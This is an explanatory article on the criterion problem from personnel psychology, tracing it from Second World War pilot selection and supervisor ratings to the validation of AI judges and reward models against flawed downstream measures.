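# The criterion problem from personnel psychology, applied to validating AI judges

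## What is the criterion problem?

The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a sound measure of success to check a test against. The name comes from personnel psychology, the study of how to choose, place and appraise workers. To check a hiring test, a psychologist compares people's scores with a later record of how well they did the job. That record is the criterion. If it is a poor record of job performance, a close match with the scores is weak evidence that the test works. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, traced the problem back to 1917 and observed that most, perhaps all, of the field's pioneers had worked on it. AI developers now face a version of it when they check an AI judge, a model that scores the outputs of other AI systems, against later results such as user votes, passed tests or sales.

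### The air crew tests of the Second World War

Before the Second World War, the American military accepted men for air cadet training if they had two years of college and passed a stringent physical examination. About 61 percent of those who entered between 1926 and 1935 failed the course, according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991). By the autumn of 1941, the Army Air Forces planned to train 30,000 pilots a year and needed a lower failure rate. Both the Army and the Navy brought in psychologists to add aptitude tests to the physical examination. The Army used written tests and apparatus tests of coordination and reaction time to give each man a "stanine" (from "standard nine"), a score from 1 to 9 for his aptitude as a pilot.

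The psychologists checked these scores against a convenient fact, whether the man completed his training. But once the tests decided who could enter training, nobody could observe how the rejected men would have done. In 1943 the Army Air Forces therefore arranged an experiment, which DuBois (1947) describes in *The Classification Program*. About ten examining boards around the country accepted 1,311 applicants for pilot training, however low their scores. Some 42 percent had failed the qualifying examination that applicants normally had to pass. The Army left the stanines off the men's service records so that instructors could not favour the high scorers. The group was not perfectly representative of applicants, since its members had volunteered to skip a preparatory college course and 159 of them never began pilot training, for reasons only partly recorded in the files. Only 20 percent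 of the 1,311 graduated.

The battery's scores predicted very well who would get through flying school. In the figures that the National Research Council reproduces, all of the men in the lowest band failed, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest. The instructors did not know the scores, so they cannot have produced this pattern by grading men according to them.

But the services wanted pilots who would fight well, and a man may do well in flying school without doing well in combat. A group of Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins set out to measure combat performance directly. They began interviewing combat pilots in the Pacific fleet in 1943 and, after more than a year of preparation, started full-scale data collection in the autumn of 1944. They asked pilots for nominations. A carrier pilot, for instance, wrote down the names of two men, living or dead, on whom he would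 be glad to fly wing, and two he would not want flying wing on him. A wingman flies beside and slightly behind another pilot to protect him, so the man answering had reason to take the question seriously. In all, 2,872 experienced combat pilots named 4,325 men.

A committee finished the analysis after Jenkins's death. Its 1950 report concluded that the tests built to predict performance in training had no marked relation to the measures of combat performance. The committee reached the same conclusion about the Army Air Forces' combat studies, which had used photographs of bomb strikes, administrative actions and ratings of combat effectiveness.

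The tests may still have been useful for choosing combat pilots. Tests that had nothing to do with combat would give this result, but so, roughly, would decent tests compared with a bad measure in a narrowed sample. A nomination is one pilot's opinion of another, and it may reflect friendship, rank or reputation as well as skill. Sixty percent of the men named received only one nomination, so for most of them the measure depended on one colleague's opinion. The sample was narrow because only graduates reached combat. The low scorers, whose failures had made the tests look so good in the control group, had mostly dropped out by then. A sample with little spread in its scores tends to give a low correlation however good the test is, a problem known as range restriction.

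Later work suggests that combat performance was at least partly predictable, but it did not resolve the matter. *A Method for Developing a Criterion for Combat Performance of Naval Aviators* (Stanley, 1973) describes a Korean War study that compared pilots' training data with their performance in combat. Most of the correlations were insignificant, but an overall psychological rating, based on everything known about a man during flight training, correlated at 0.32 with the ratings his peers and superiors later gave him in combat. The Navy was still choosing pilots by their chance of completing flight training when Stanley, a naval officer, wrote his thesis.

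Jenkins had drawn his own lesson in a 1946 article titled "Validity for What?" The air crew tests were valid for predicting who would finish flying school, but nobody had shown them to be valid for predicting who would fight well. A test can be valid only for predicting some particular thing, and somebody has to decide what that thing is and find a way to measure it. Psychologists had mostly neglected both tasks. Jenkins remarked that a search of the literature from 1920 to 1940 would turn up hundreds of articles on constructing predictors and almost none on the criteria they were meant to predict. Two decades later, the industrial psychologist Rains Wallace complained that the profession still concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

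### The basic terms

An ordinary job makes the vocabulary easier to follow than air combat does. Suppose that a company gives everyone who applies for a sales position a test of persuasive skill, hires a number of them, and a year later looks up how much each one has sold. The test score is the *predictor*. The year's sales volume is the *actual criterion*, the measure that the company in practice uses to stand for success. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between the two:

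r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

Here X is the test score, Y is sales volume, cov(X, Y) is their covariance (the degree to which they rise and fall together), and s_X and s_Y are their standard deviations. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if sales rise in a perfect straight line with test scores and 0 if the two have no linear relation. For comparison, Stanley puts the validity of the wartime Army battery at about 0.50, with passing or failing primary flight training as the criterion.

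However, the company also expects a good salesperson to keep customers coming back, promise only what the product can do, file accurate paperwork, and give new colleagues some help. Together with this year's sales, these make up the *ultimate criterion*, which is everything that success consists of for the purpose at hand. It is an ideal, and no company ever measures it in full.

Sales volume only partly matches this ideal. The part of sales volume that reflects the ideal is its *criterion relevance*. What the ideal includes and the sales figures omit, such as returning customers, is *criterion deficiency*. Sales figures also vary for reasons unrelated to the salesperson's merit, which is *criterion contamination*. For example, an employee in a rich district full of old customers sells more than one in a poor district where nobody has heard of the firm. Contamination from circumstances outside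 the person's control is called *opportunity bias*. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that critics have long made both complaints about objective measures like sales volume and production records. These records measure only part of performance, and differences in working conditions distort them.

It is best to distinguish random error from contamination, although both add unwanted variation to the criterion. If a large order arrives on 2 January instead of 30 December, a salesperson's annual figure falls through bad luck, but such luck tends to cancel out over several years. The advantage of a rich territory does not cancel out as long as the same person keeps it, so ten years of data would only measure that advantage more precisely.

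Contamination damages a validation study most when it is related to the predictor. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions on the job. The rating may be high because of the score, in which case the test and the criterion would agree regardless of how well the employee makes decisions. The sales company would make the same mistake if it gave its best territories to the applicants who had done best on the test. A year later the high scorers would have sold more, but possibly only because they had better territories. The Army left the stanines off its trainees' records to guard against this kind of contamination.

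### Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

The idea of an ultimate criterion owes much to Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who served in the Army's program and edited its volume on methods, *Problems and Techniques*. In that volume, Thorndike (1947) sorted criteria into three levels, and he brought the scheme into civilian practice with his 1949 textbook, *Personnel Selection*. An immediate criterion is the first to become available, such as a pilot's graduation from primary flight training. Intermediate criteria come later, in advanced training or on the job, such as graduation from the advanced course, a score in aerial gunnery, or a rating by a superior. The ultimate criterion is the final goal of the selection or training effort. For a bombardier, Thorndike suggested, the goal might be to drop every bomb in combat with maximum precision on the designated target. He added that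 even this was too simple, because a bombardier also had to fire a gun. A complete statement of the goal usually has several parts.

A criterion's level does not depend only on when it is collected. Thorndike classed a superior's rating as intermediate even when the superior gave it in the theatre of combat, because what ultimately matters is how well the pilot performs, not how an officer rates the pilot. By the same reasoning, the Navy's wingman nominations were also an intermediate criterion. Although they were collected at the right place and time, they were still opinions about performance.

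People settle for the lower rungs partly because those measures still carry some information. A man who fails primary training, for example, will never become a combat pilot. But the main reason is that measures usually become harder to obtain and interpret as they get closer to the goal. Combat records reached the Army's psychologists late in the war, incomplete and in no uniform format. Even when a score existed, it was often hard to tell who had earned it. If a crew bombs accurately by radar, the credit may belong to the bombardier, the radar observer, the navigator or the pilot, and an analyst can't separate their contributions if they always fly together. The sales company faces a milder form of the same choice. It can get marks from the product training course within a month and sales figures within a year. A fair estimate of what an employee has been worth to the firm might take a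 decade, by which time the employee's managers, products and territory will all have changed.

If validation stops at a low rung, a test may predict the criterion through a part of it that doesn't matter for the real purpose. Thorndike's example was a vocabulary test given to future gunners. The test might predict gunnery school grades well, because schools reward people who are good with words, so the study would look successful even if the test were useless for picking men who could hit an attacking fighter. Thorndike therefore ranked relevance above every other requirement of a criterion. He considered random error much less serious because it only weakens relationships and a larger sample can make up for it, whereas systematic irrelevant variation can create a relationship that is useless for the real purpose.

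### From hiring tests to AI judges

An AI judge is a language model or a reward model that scores or ranks the outputs of other AI systems. A language model judge reads a request and one or two responses, usually with written instructions on what to look for, then grades the single response or picks the better of the two. A reward model is a neural network that outputs a single number for each response, and developers commonly train it on records of which response people preferred. Developers use both kinds of judge to compare systems, select the best of several drafts, and train the model whose outputs the judge scores (the *policy*).

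If an AI judge grades solutions to arithmetic problems, a developer with an answer key can count how often it marks a right answer as right. Much of what people ask of AI systems has no such key. A letter of condolence or a plan for a small business has no correct label, and competent readers who grade it by hand will often disagree. The developer can instead compare the judge's scores with a *downstream measure*, a result observed after or apart from the scoring, such as which responses users voted for or how much each sales assistant sold. The Army's psychologists did the same. They had no labels showing which applicants were good pilots, so they tested the men, sent them to flying school and counted who passed.

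The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Personnel selection | Validation of an AI judge |
|---|---|
| Hiring test | AI judge |
| Test score (the predictor) | Judge's score (the predictor) |
| Worker | AI output, or a whole AI system |
| Measured job performance, such as sales volume (the actual criterion) | Downstream measure, such as votes, passed tests or sales (the actual criterion) |
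| Everything the employer wants from the worker (the ultimate criterion) | Everything the user or developer wants from the output (the ultimate criterion) |
| A rich or poor sales territory (opportunity bias) | A user base that is easy or hard to please (opportunity bias) |

The worker in the hiring case can correspond to either a single response or a whole AI system. A developer can therefore correlate a judge's scores with results across responses or across systems, and the two correlations may differ a good deal. A judge whose errors on single responses are large but random can still rank ten systems correctly, because the errors average out over thousands of responses. Evidence that a judge ranks systems well is therefore weak support for using it to choose between two drafts of one letter.

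The parallel is also loose in one respect, because a hiring test examines people before they have done any of the work, while an AI judge examines the work itself. The judge is therefore closer to a supervisor who grades finished work than to a paper test, and it is less obvious that the judge is what needs checking. Thorndike met the same complication in gunnery. The School of Aviation Medicine had developed a sighting test that seemed to some observers as close to combat firing as almost anything in the training course. He thought it rather futile to "validate" such a test against the existing training grades, because the test had about as good a claim to be the standard as the grades had. Suppose a judge examines each response at length and finds factual errors in it, and the downstream measure is a user's vote after a few seconds of reading. A low correlation between the two would show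 that they differ, but not that the judge is wrong.

### Why the criterion is harder to check than the test

Psychologists can validate a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, but they usually have no empirical standard for validating the criterion itself. Gottfredson makes this the centre of the criterion problem. The sales company might check sales volume against the profit from each customer over five years. But five-year profit then becomes the criterion, and it too omits some of what the company wants and depends on the territory. For Thorndike, this series of checks ended at the ultimate criterion, which has no higher standard above it. People can decide what belongs in the ultimate criterion only by reasoning about their purposes, which he warned might involve "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching".

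Researchers can compare several imperfect criteria with one another, as the Army's psychologists did with grades and ratings from successive stages of training. Agreement between two measures gives some support to both, but they may also agree because they share a fault. For example, an employee's sales volume and sales commission will correlate almost perfectly, and a rich territory will inflate both.

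Disagreement is even harder to interpret. Stanley describes research on Navy crews of the F-4 fighter that used two measures of performance in operational squadrons: the commanding officer's rating of the pilot, and whether the pilot had been involved in an accident or another serious incident. Of the 101 pilots with usable records, 25 had. The two measures correlated at −0.40, so better-rated pilots tended to have fewer incidents, but the relation was far from close. This seemed to suggest that flying well and flying safely might not be the same thing, but the correlation is equally consistent with commanders' ratings being inaccurate, or with accidents being too rare and too dependent on luck to reveal much about a pilot. In Thorndike's terms, neither measure was ultimate, so neither could be used to correct the other.

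This is why Gottfredson describes choosing a criterion as ultimately a judgment about how highly an organization values different types of performance. If the sales company cares more about repeat customers than about this year's revenue, sales volume is the wrong criterion for its test, and even a very high correlation between test scores and sales volume would not reveal the mistake.

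## How good were the measures of job performance?

Personnel psychologists have mostly measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) describes such ratings as the field's primary criterion. Ratings cost little, exist for almost every job, and can in principle cover everything the employer wants. The main alternative has been the records that companies already keep, such as output, sales, accidents and absence. Researchers have found serious faults in both ratings and records.

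### Agreement between supervisors

Two supervisors who both know how well someone works should give that person similar ratings. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled the studies that had checked this and found an average correlation of only 0.52 for overall job performance. Shen (2014), defending the figure against critics who thought it too low, notes that it rests on 40 studies with a total sample of 14,650. If the two supervisors are equally good judges and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.52 means that about half of the variance in one supervisor's ratings is shared with the other's. Colleagues of equal rank agreed even less than supervisors. Raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other, so one supervisor's ratings can look dependable even when a second supervisor would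 disagree with them.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give a newer and better estimate of 0.65 in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. They combined 132 samples by a method that keeps very large studies from dominating the average. Agreement was lower for managers (0.57) than for other workers (0.68), and they advise against using any single average for all jobs. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, cite a higher, provisional estimate of about 0.80 for two raters who watch the same worker at the same time and in the same setting. Some of the usual disagreement therefore probably arises because supervisors see different parts of a person's work.

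Even perfect agreement would not show that ratings are accurate, because supervisors can share a bias. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, pooled 74 studies of white raters and 14 of black raters. Each group tended to give higher ratings to workers of its own race. The correlation between race and rating was 0.18 for white raters and −0.22 for black raters. Real differences in performance are unlikely to explain both results unless the two groups rated very different people. In a firm where all the supervisors are white, such a bias would make their ratings agree more closely.

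### Known errors in ratings

A supervisor who thinks well of an employee tends to give high marks for everything, an error that psychologists call halo. In 1920 Edward Thorndike, Robert's father, complained that raters were "unable to analyze out these different aspects" of a person and rate each separately. In Jackson and colleagues' data, supervisors distinguished little between aspects of performance. In two samples of British managers, the differences between a person's standing on one dimension and another, such as teamwork and customer focus, accounted for between 1 and 11 percent of the variance in ratings. But some of this uniformity is real. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, report that facets of performance correlate positively and that halo alone does not explain why. People who plan their work well may also tend to write clear reports.

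Leniency is the habit of rating everyone too high. It varies between supervisors, partly with temperament. A meta-analysis by Michael Harari, described in Lab Manager's *Supervisors' Personality Traits Can Have an Outsized Influence on Job Performance Appraisal* (2014), found that agreeable supervisors give higher ratings. Leniency is also widespread. In *External practitioner perspectives on validating selection tools against performance ratings*, Winterberg and Haudek (2024) draw on their experience validating hiring tools for client companies. They describe the ratings in those companies' files as overwhelmingly problematic, with most raters too lenient and office politics obscuring the results.

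Liking is harder to classify. A supervisor may overrate a worker they like, but they may also like the worker because the work was good. Foster and colleagues cite research in which workers received higher ratings the more closely they matched the rater's idea of a model employee.

Supervisors also see only a fraction of the work they rate, so they have to judge a whole year from what they happened to observe and what others told them. In a 2015 conference debate, which Pulakos introduces in *Background to the Debate*, Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane argued for abolishing performance ratings. They compared supervisors with boxing judges, who frequently disagree even though they have the far simpler job of counting the punches that land.

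Finally, a rater who knows an employee's test score may let it influence the rating. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell raters beforehand that a person or group has done well or badly. *A meta-analytic review of the performance-cue bias*, from Montana State University, covers 43 samples and 4,013 participants. Raters who were told that the target had done well gave higher ratings than those who were told it had done badly. A test score differs from a report of past performance, but a very high or low score would very likely have some effect too.

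All these errors are easier to define than to detect. In Pulakos's debate, Murphy and the other opponents of ratings imagined one supervisor who gives mostly 4s and 5s and another who gives 2s and 3s. The first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better workers, and in an ordinary workplace there may be no way to tell which.

### Splitting the variance into parts

Researchers separate the worker's contribution to a rating from the supervisor's. In a simple example, a generous supervisor and a strict one each rate the same three workers from 1 to 10.

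| | Generous supervisor | Strict supervisor | Worker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Worker B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Worker C | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Supervisor's average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The average of all six ratings is 5. Worker A's average is 2 points above that and worker C's is 2 points below. These differences are *worker effects*. The generous supervisor's ratings average 2 points above 5 and the strict supervisor's 2 points below, and these differences are *rater effects*. With these effects alone, the generous supervisor would give worker A 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. The actual rating is 10, and the extra point is a *worker-by-rater effect*, meaning that this supervisor thinks more of worker A than A's general standing and the supervisor's usual generosity would predict. With only one rating of each worker from each supervisor, nobody can tell such an effect from random error.

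Each part's share is the sum of its squared effects over the six ratings, divided by the total for all three parts. The sums are 16 for worker effects, 24 for rater effects and 4 for worker-by-rater effects, which total 44. The shares are therefore 36, 55 and 9 percent. Published studies use hundreds of workers and adjust for chance, but the idea is the same.

The harm from rater effects depends on who rates whom. If both supervisors rate everybody, each supervisor's leniency or strictness shifts all the workers' scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. When ranking workers, one could then drop the 24 from the total, and the workers' share would rise to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. But if the strict supervisor rates only worker A and the generous one rates only worker C, the best worker, A, gets a 4 and the worst, C, gets a 5. Most employees have one supervisor, so differences in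 leniency distort comparisons across a company.

In real data, much of the variance in ratings comes from the rater. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of managers, 2,350 and 2,142 people, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62 percent of the variance in one set and 53 percent in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21 and 25 percent, and random error for 11 and 18 percent. The study could not separate a rater's general leniency from their opinions of particular people, so the rater's share includes both.

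These percentages vary widely with the method. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020), in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, note that later researchers have questioned the type of statistical model that Scullen and colleagues used, and that other studies had put the general worker effect anywhere from 3.5 to 24 percent. In a separate analysis of supervisors alone, Jackson and colleagues could estimate each effect separately. In a sample of 392 managers at a British manufacturer, worker effects made up 29 percent of the variance in scores on single dimensions and 50 percent in overall scores averaged across dimensions and supervisors. Rater effects accounted for 17 to 22 percent and worker-by-rater effects for 26 to 34 percent. Averaging therefore helps, but about half of the variance in the averaged scores still depended on who did the rating.

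### The 2024 dispute over hiring tests

Foster and colleagues argue from these studies that hiring tests predict performance better than their correlations suggest. By their account, even the best tests rarely correlate above 0.20 with performance ratings. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so such a test seems to explain just 4 percent of the variance in performance. But applicants usually take the test before they have met their future supervisor, so the score can't predict whether that supervisor will be generous or strict. Foster and colleagues therefore count only worker effects as predictable, and put these at about 25 percent of the variance in ratings. The test then explains 0.04 / 0.25, or 16 percent, of the predictable variance. A combination of four common selection methods (a structured interview and measures of mental ability, personality and emotional intelligence) explained 16.4 percent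 of the total variance, or about 66 percent of the predictable part.

Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, replied that much more than 25 percent of the variance is predictable. That figure comes from studies that mix ratings by bosses, peers and subordinates, and it covers only what all these groups see in a worker across every dimension. Suppose bosses agree that someone is excellent while his peers agree that he is mediocre. The bosses' shared view is stable, and a test might well predict it. Earlier research had found correlations between such group-specific views and common hiring measures. When Sackett and colleagues added up all the consistent differences between workers in Jackson and colleagues' 2020 data, they got 52.5 or 67.7 percent, depending on whether they treated differences between rating items as error. With the higher figure, a test that correlates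 at 0.20 explains 5.9 percent of the predictable variance, hardly better than the original 4 percent.

*Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) showed that the proposed calculation amounts to an old correction for unreliable ratings, with the corrected correlation then squared. The calculation assumes that agreement between raters is 0.25, but meta-analyses typically find 0.50 to 0.60. It can also give absurd results, since a test that correlated at 0.60 with ratings would explain 144 percent of the predictable variance.

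In *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?*, Ozkum questioned a different assumption. The 66 percent figure is right only if the tests predict none of the variance outside the worker effects. In a simulation of 1,000 cases, the tests explained 9.8 percent of the worker-related variance, whereas Foster and colleagues' method implied 56 percent. However, the simulation derived the test scores from overall performance, so they could correlate with every part of the ratings, including the part due to the rater. The simulation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption, but synthetic data can't show whether that assumption holds for real workers.

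Sackett and colleagues' argument is stronger for ordinary validation studies. These normally use only supervisors as raters, so a view of a worker that supervisors share counts as part of the worker effect. Sackett and colleagues' figure also fits the agreement of 0.65 in the newest meta-analysis.

Consistent differences in ratings may still lack criterion relevance. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a bias supervisors share against some group would inflate the worker effects, and Winterberg and Haudek warn that these effects can contain criterion contamination. If every boss in a firm favours people who stay late, those people will get predictably higher ratings whether or not staying late produces any useful work. This objection applies equally to the lower and higher estimates, so neither 25 nor 68 percent is an estimate of how much of a rating reflects performance.

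### Output, sales, accidents and absence

Records avoid the supervisor's opinion, but each kind has its own version of the deficiency and contamination found in sales volume.

| Record | What it omits | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Quality, care of equipment, help to colleagues | Slow machines, late materials, a run of difficult orders |
| Sales | Repeat custom, honest promises to customers | Territory, prices, advertising |
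| Accidents | Everything about the work except its safety, and risks that happened to end well | Dangerous tasks, hours of exposure, pressure not to report |
| Absence | Everything the person does while at work | Illness, sick children, the terms of sick pay |

*Objective Criterion Measures*, by Borman, Pulakos and Raghavan, reviews eight common objective measures, including staff turnover and production rates, and finds that deficiency, where a measure leaves out part of the job, is a particular problem. Objective measures also tend to be less consistent from one occasion to the next, particularly in complex jobs, according to The Financial Gazette's *Subjective vs objective performance measures* (2025), which cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Sturman and colleagues.

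Records also depend on human judgment, because somebody has to decide what to count. If one employee misses twenty days for an operation and another misses ten separate Mondays, the first has the worse record when the company counts days, and the second when it counts episodes. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) rejects the division into objective and subjective measures because somebody always has to decide which aspects of a job matter and where a person stands on each. Calling a measure "objective" may give people too much confidence in the result.

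*On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer and colleagues, 1995) found an average correlation of 0.39 between ratings and records, even after correcting for measurement error. Ratings and records would agree more closely if both measured the same thing well. Each accounts for only about 15 percent of the variance in the other, so a test that predicts sales may fail to predict ratings of the same salespeople. As with the F-4 pilots' ratings and accident records, the low correlation doesn't show which measure is flawed.

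### Better forms and better training

Psychologists spent decades trying to make ratings more precise. Many blamed vague rating scales, and replaced words like "good" and "poor" with descriptions of behaviour. The top mark for handling complaints, for example, might read "calls the customer back the same day and explains what went wrong". Psychologists wrote many papers on how to build these "behaviourally anchored" scales. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr, who had both published on such scales, judged the gains so small that they called for a moratorium on research into rating formats.

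Training raters did a little better. Some courses warned them against halo and leniency, and others taught them shared definitions of each dimension and of good and bad performance. Murphy and the other opponents of ratings concede that both kinds work to a degree. Raters told to avoid very high marks give somewhat fewer of them, and raters with shared definitions agree a bit more. But neither kind markedly improved ratings in organizations. The supervisors in Jackson and colleagues' study had practised on mock assessments and compared their ratings, but rater-related effects still accounted for at least half of the variance.

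One possible reason is that supervisors don't remember behaviour in the form that the scales require. The National Research Council describes research suggesting that they turn what they see into general impressions, such as "mature" or "hard-working", and store those. A supervisor asked later how often an employee calls customers back may be reconstructing the answer from the impression. Another is motive. Murphy and his fellow debaters argue that most raters can rate accurately but have other goals, which is plausible when a low mark may deny an employee a pay rise and damage the supervisor's relationship with them. A clearer form would not change those goals. In 1991 the Council reported that researchers in the newest studies seemed to reject precise measurement as an impractical goal and were turning to the conditions under which supervisors rate.

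Studies showed little gain from reforming rating forms, but that verdict may have been too harsh, because researchers had no good criterion for the ratings themselves. They mostly judged a form by how much halo and leniency remained in the marks. Teaching slides from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2021) point out that these "errors" are poor indicators of a rating's quality. If good workers are good at most things, a form that forces supervisors to vary each worker's marks could make the ratings worse. The slides also note that Landy declared the moratorium lifted in 2009.

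### The case for ratings

Defenders of ratings argue that disagreement between raters is not all error. One supervisor may see an employee meet clients while another sees the same employee run a warehouse, and the employee may be better at one than the other. In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) reviewed the evidence on ratings from bosses, peers and subordinates. They concluded that the differences between these groups' ratings are more than halo and may represent equally valid views of the same person.

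Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate how much this could matter by borrowing a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates perform several exercises. In those ratings, 34 to 38 percent of the variance reflected differences in how candidates did from one exercise to another. When they counted a similar share of the systematic rater variance in supervisors' ratings as information rather than error, reliability came closer to the usual standards. The figure comes from a more controlled setting than an ordinary office, and they offer the result only as an approximation.

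Ratings also cover work that company records don't capture. When the psychologist Walter Borman studied how supervisors think about performance, their categories included initiative, maturity and supportive leadership, which sales records don't measure. A supervisor who knows that a salesperson had the worst territory in the region, or spent a month training newcomers, can allow for that. But a supervisor may also give a higher rating because they like the salesperson, and the reason can't be determined from the rating alone.

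## What does a flawed criterion do to a validity estimate?

Ratings and company records are imperfect measures of job performance, but an employer who relies on them may still choose the right test, depending on what is wrong with the measure. Random error makes every test look weaker than it is but doesn't change how the tests rank. Deficiency and contamination can make a test look weaker or stronger than it is, and they can make the worse of two tests look like the better one.

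### Random error

Suppose that a supervisor's rating, Y, is the sum of two unrelated parts. One is T, the average of the ratings a worker would get from all the supervisors who might have given one. The other is random error. If the error is also unrelated to the test score, X, it has no effect on the covariance between test and rating, so cov(X, Y) = cov(X, T). But it does spread the ratings out, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Criterion reliability, r_YY, is the share of the variance in Y that is not random error, so s_T = s_Y × √r_YY. Putting these together gives the attenuation formula:

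r_XY = r_XT × √r_YY

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the older estimate for a single supervisor, the square root is 0.72, so a test that correlates at 0.50 with T will correlate at only 0.36 with the ratings. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) point out in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52* that even a test that predicted T perfectly would reach only 0.72. They calculate that averaging ratings raises the reliability to 0.68 with two supervisors and 0.76 with three. The test that correlates at 0.50 with T would then correlate with the average at 0.41 and 0.44, respectively.

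Company records contain random error too. In a study of supermarket cashiers, the number of items a cashier processed per minute in one week correlated 0.80 with the number in another week. The average over four weeks had a reliability of 0.95.

The factor √r_YY is the same for every test that an employer checks against the same ratings, so random error in the ratings can't change which test has the highest true correlation with them. Gottfredson concludes that, given a large enough sample, a less reliable criterion will lead an employer to choose the same tests and applicants as a more reliable one that measures the same thing.

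However, the sample may have to be much larger. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50 and 0.40 with T, and the criterion's reliability is 0.25. The observed correlations will be about 0.25 and 0.20. The gap between the tests has halved, but the chance variation from sample to sample has not, so the employer needs at least four times as many workers to tell the tests apart.

### Two judges and a flawed criterion

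Deficiency and contamination are harder to deal with. Suppose that a developer has to choose between two AI judges that score answers to questions about medicines. The answers vary in correctness (A), due caution (B) and attractive style (S). These traits are independent of one another, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The developer wants answers that are correct and cautious, in equal measure, and does not care about style. With E for random error in the judges' scores, also with a standard deviation of 1, the example is:

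- ultimate criterion = (A + B)/√2
- judge 1 = (A + B + E)/√3
- judge 2 = (A + S + E)/√3

Dividing by √2 or √3 gives each sum a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two such sums is the number of traits they share divided by the product of their divisors. Judge 1 shares two traits with the ultimate criterion, so its true validity is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. Judge 2 shares only correctness, so its true validity is half that, 0.41.

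The developer can't observe the ultimate criterion and has to use an actual criterion instead. The table gives the validity coefficients that several actual criteria would produce.

| Criterion | Flaw | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A + B)/√2 | None | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| A | Omits caution | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (A + B + S)/√3 | Includes style | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (A + S)/√2 | Omits caution and includes style | 0.41 | 0.82 |
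| (A + S)/√2 with random error, reliability 0.49 | The same, plus random error | 0.29 | 0.57 |

An answer key that records only correctness is deficient. It gives Judge 1 no credit for detecting caution, so the judges tie. Ratings from a panel of pharmacists who value both correctness and caution but are also swayed by good writing would be contaminated, and the judges would tie again. Ordinary users might notice mistakes and enjoy the style but not notice that a warning is missing. Their votes would be both deficient and contaminated, and would reverse the judges' order, giving the worse judge the coefficient that the better one would get from a criterion with neither flaw.

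Random error in the votes multiplies both coefficients by √0.49, or 0.7. The developer might discover this by asking two groups of users to vote on the same answers and finding that the groups' votes correlate at 0.49. Dividing each coefficient by 0.7 corrects for the unreliability and gives 0.41 and 0.82, which are still in the wrong order and as far apart as they would be without random error. Both groups like good style, so its effect is part of what they agree on, and the calculation treats it as a sound part of the criterion. Collecting more votes would have the same result.

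A flawed criterion can also make validity look too high. Against correctness alone, judge 2 scores 0.58, well above its true validity of 0.41. Or suppose the developer had also wanted answers to be easy to follow, a third independent trait of equal importance that neither judge detects. The true validities would then be 0.67 and 0.33, and the original criterion of correctness and caution would overstate both.

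### Brogden and Taylor's four kinds of bias

The classic account of these faults is Brogden and Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950). Like Jenkins, they thought psychologists had neglected criteria. They divided criterion bias into four kinds: deficiency, contamination, distortion and scale unit bias. SIOP's teaching text still uses this classification.

*Criterion distortion* means combining the right elements in the wrong proportions. If the developer's measure gave correctness three times the weight of caution, judge 1 would score 0.73 and judge 2 would score 0.55. The better judge would still come first, but by much less than it should. Deficiency and contamination are in a sense extreme cases of the same mistake, because a deficient criterion gives no weight to something that matters and a contaminated one gives weight to something that doesn't.

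*Scale unit bias* means that equal steps on a scale do not represent equal differences in what it is supposed to measure. Suppose three business plans are worth 0, 1 and 10 to the user, who gives them one, two and three stars. One judge identifies only the worthless plan and scores the three plans 0, 1 and 1. Another identifies only the excellent plan and scores them 0, 0 and 1. Both judges' scores correlate at 0.87 with the stars, but the first judge's scores correlate at 0.58 with the plans' actual value and the second's at nearly 1. The user ranked the plans perfectly, but the evenly spaced stars don't show that finding the best plan matters far more than avoiding the worst.

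Gottfredson, following Brogden and Taylor, notes that when the purpose is to choose a test, bias in the criterion does harm only if it is correlated with the tests being compared. In the medicines example, suppose that the panel's marks were contaminated not by style but by the popularity of the topic, which is unrelated to either judge's scores. The judges' validity estimates would be 0.67 and 0.33. Both are too low, but judge 1 still correctly looks twice as good as judge 2. Yet the criterion contaminated by style and the one contaminated by popularity both correlate with the ultimate criterion at 0.82, so knowing how good a criterion is overall is not enough to tell whether it will lead to the right choice of judge. One must also know whether its faults are related to the judges' scores, which Gottfredson concedes is difficult to find out.

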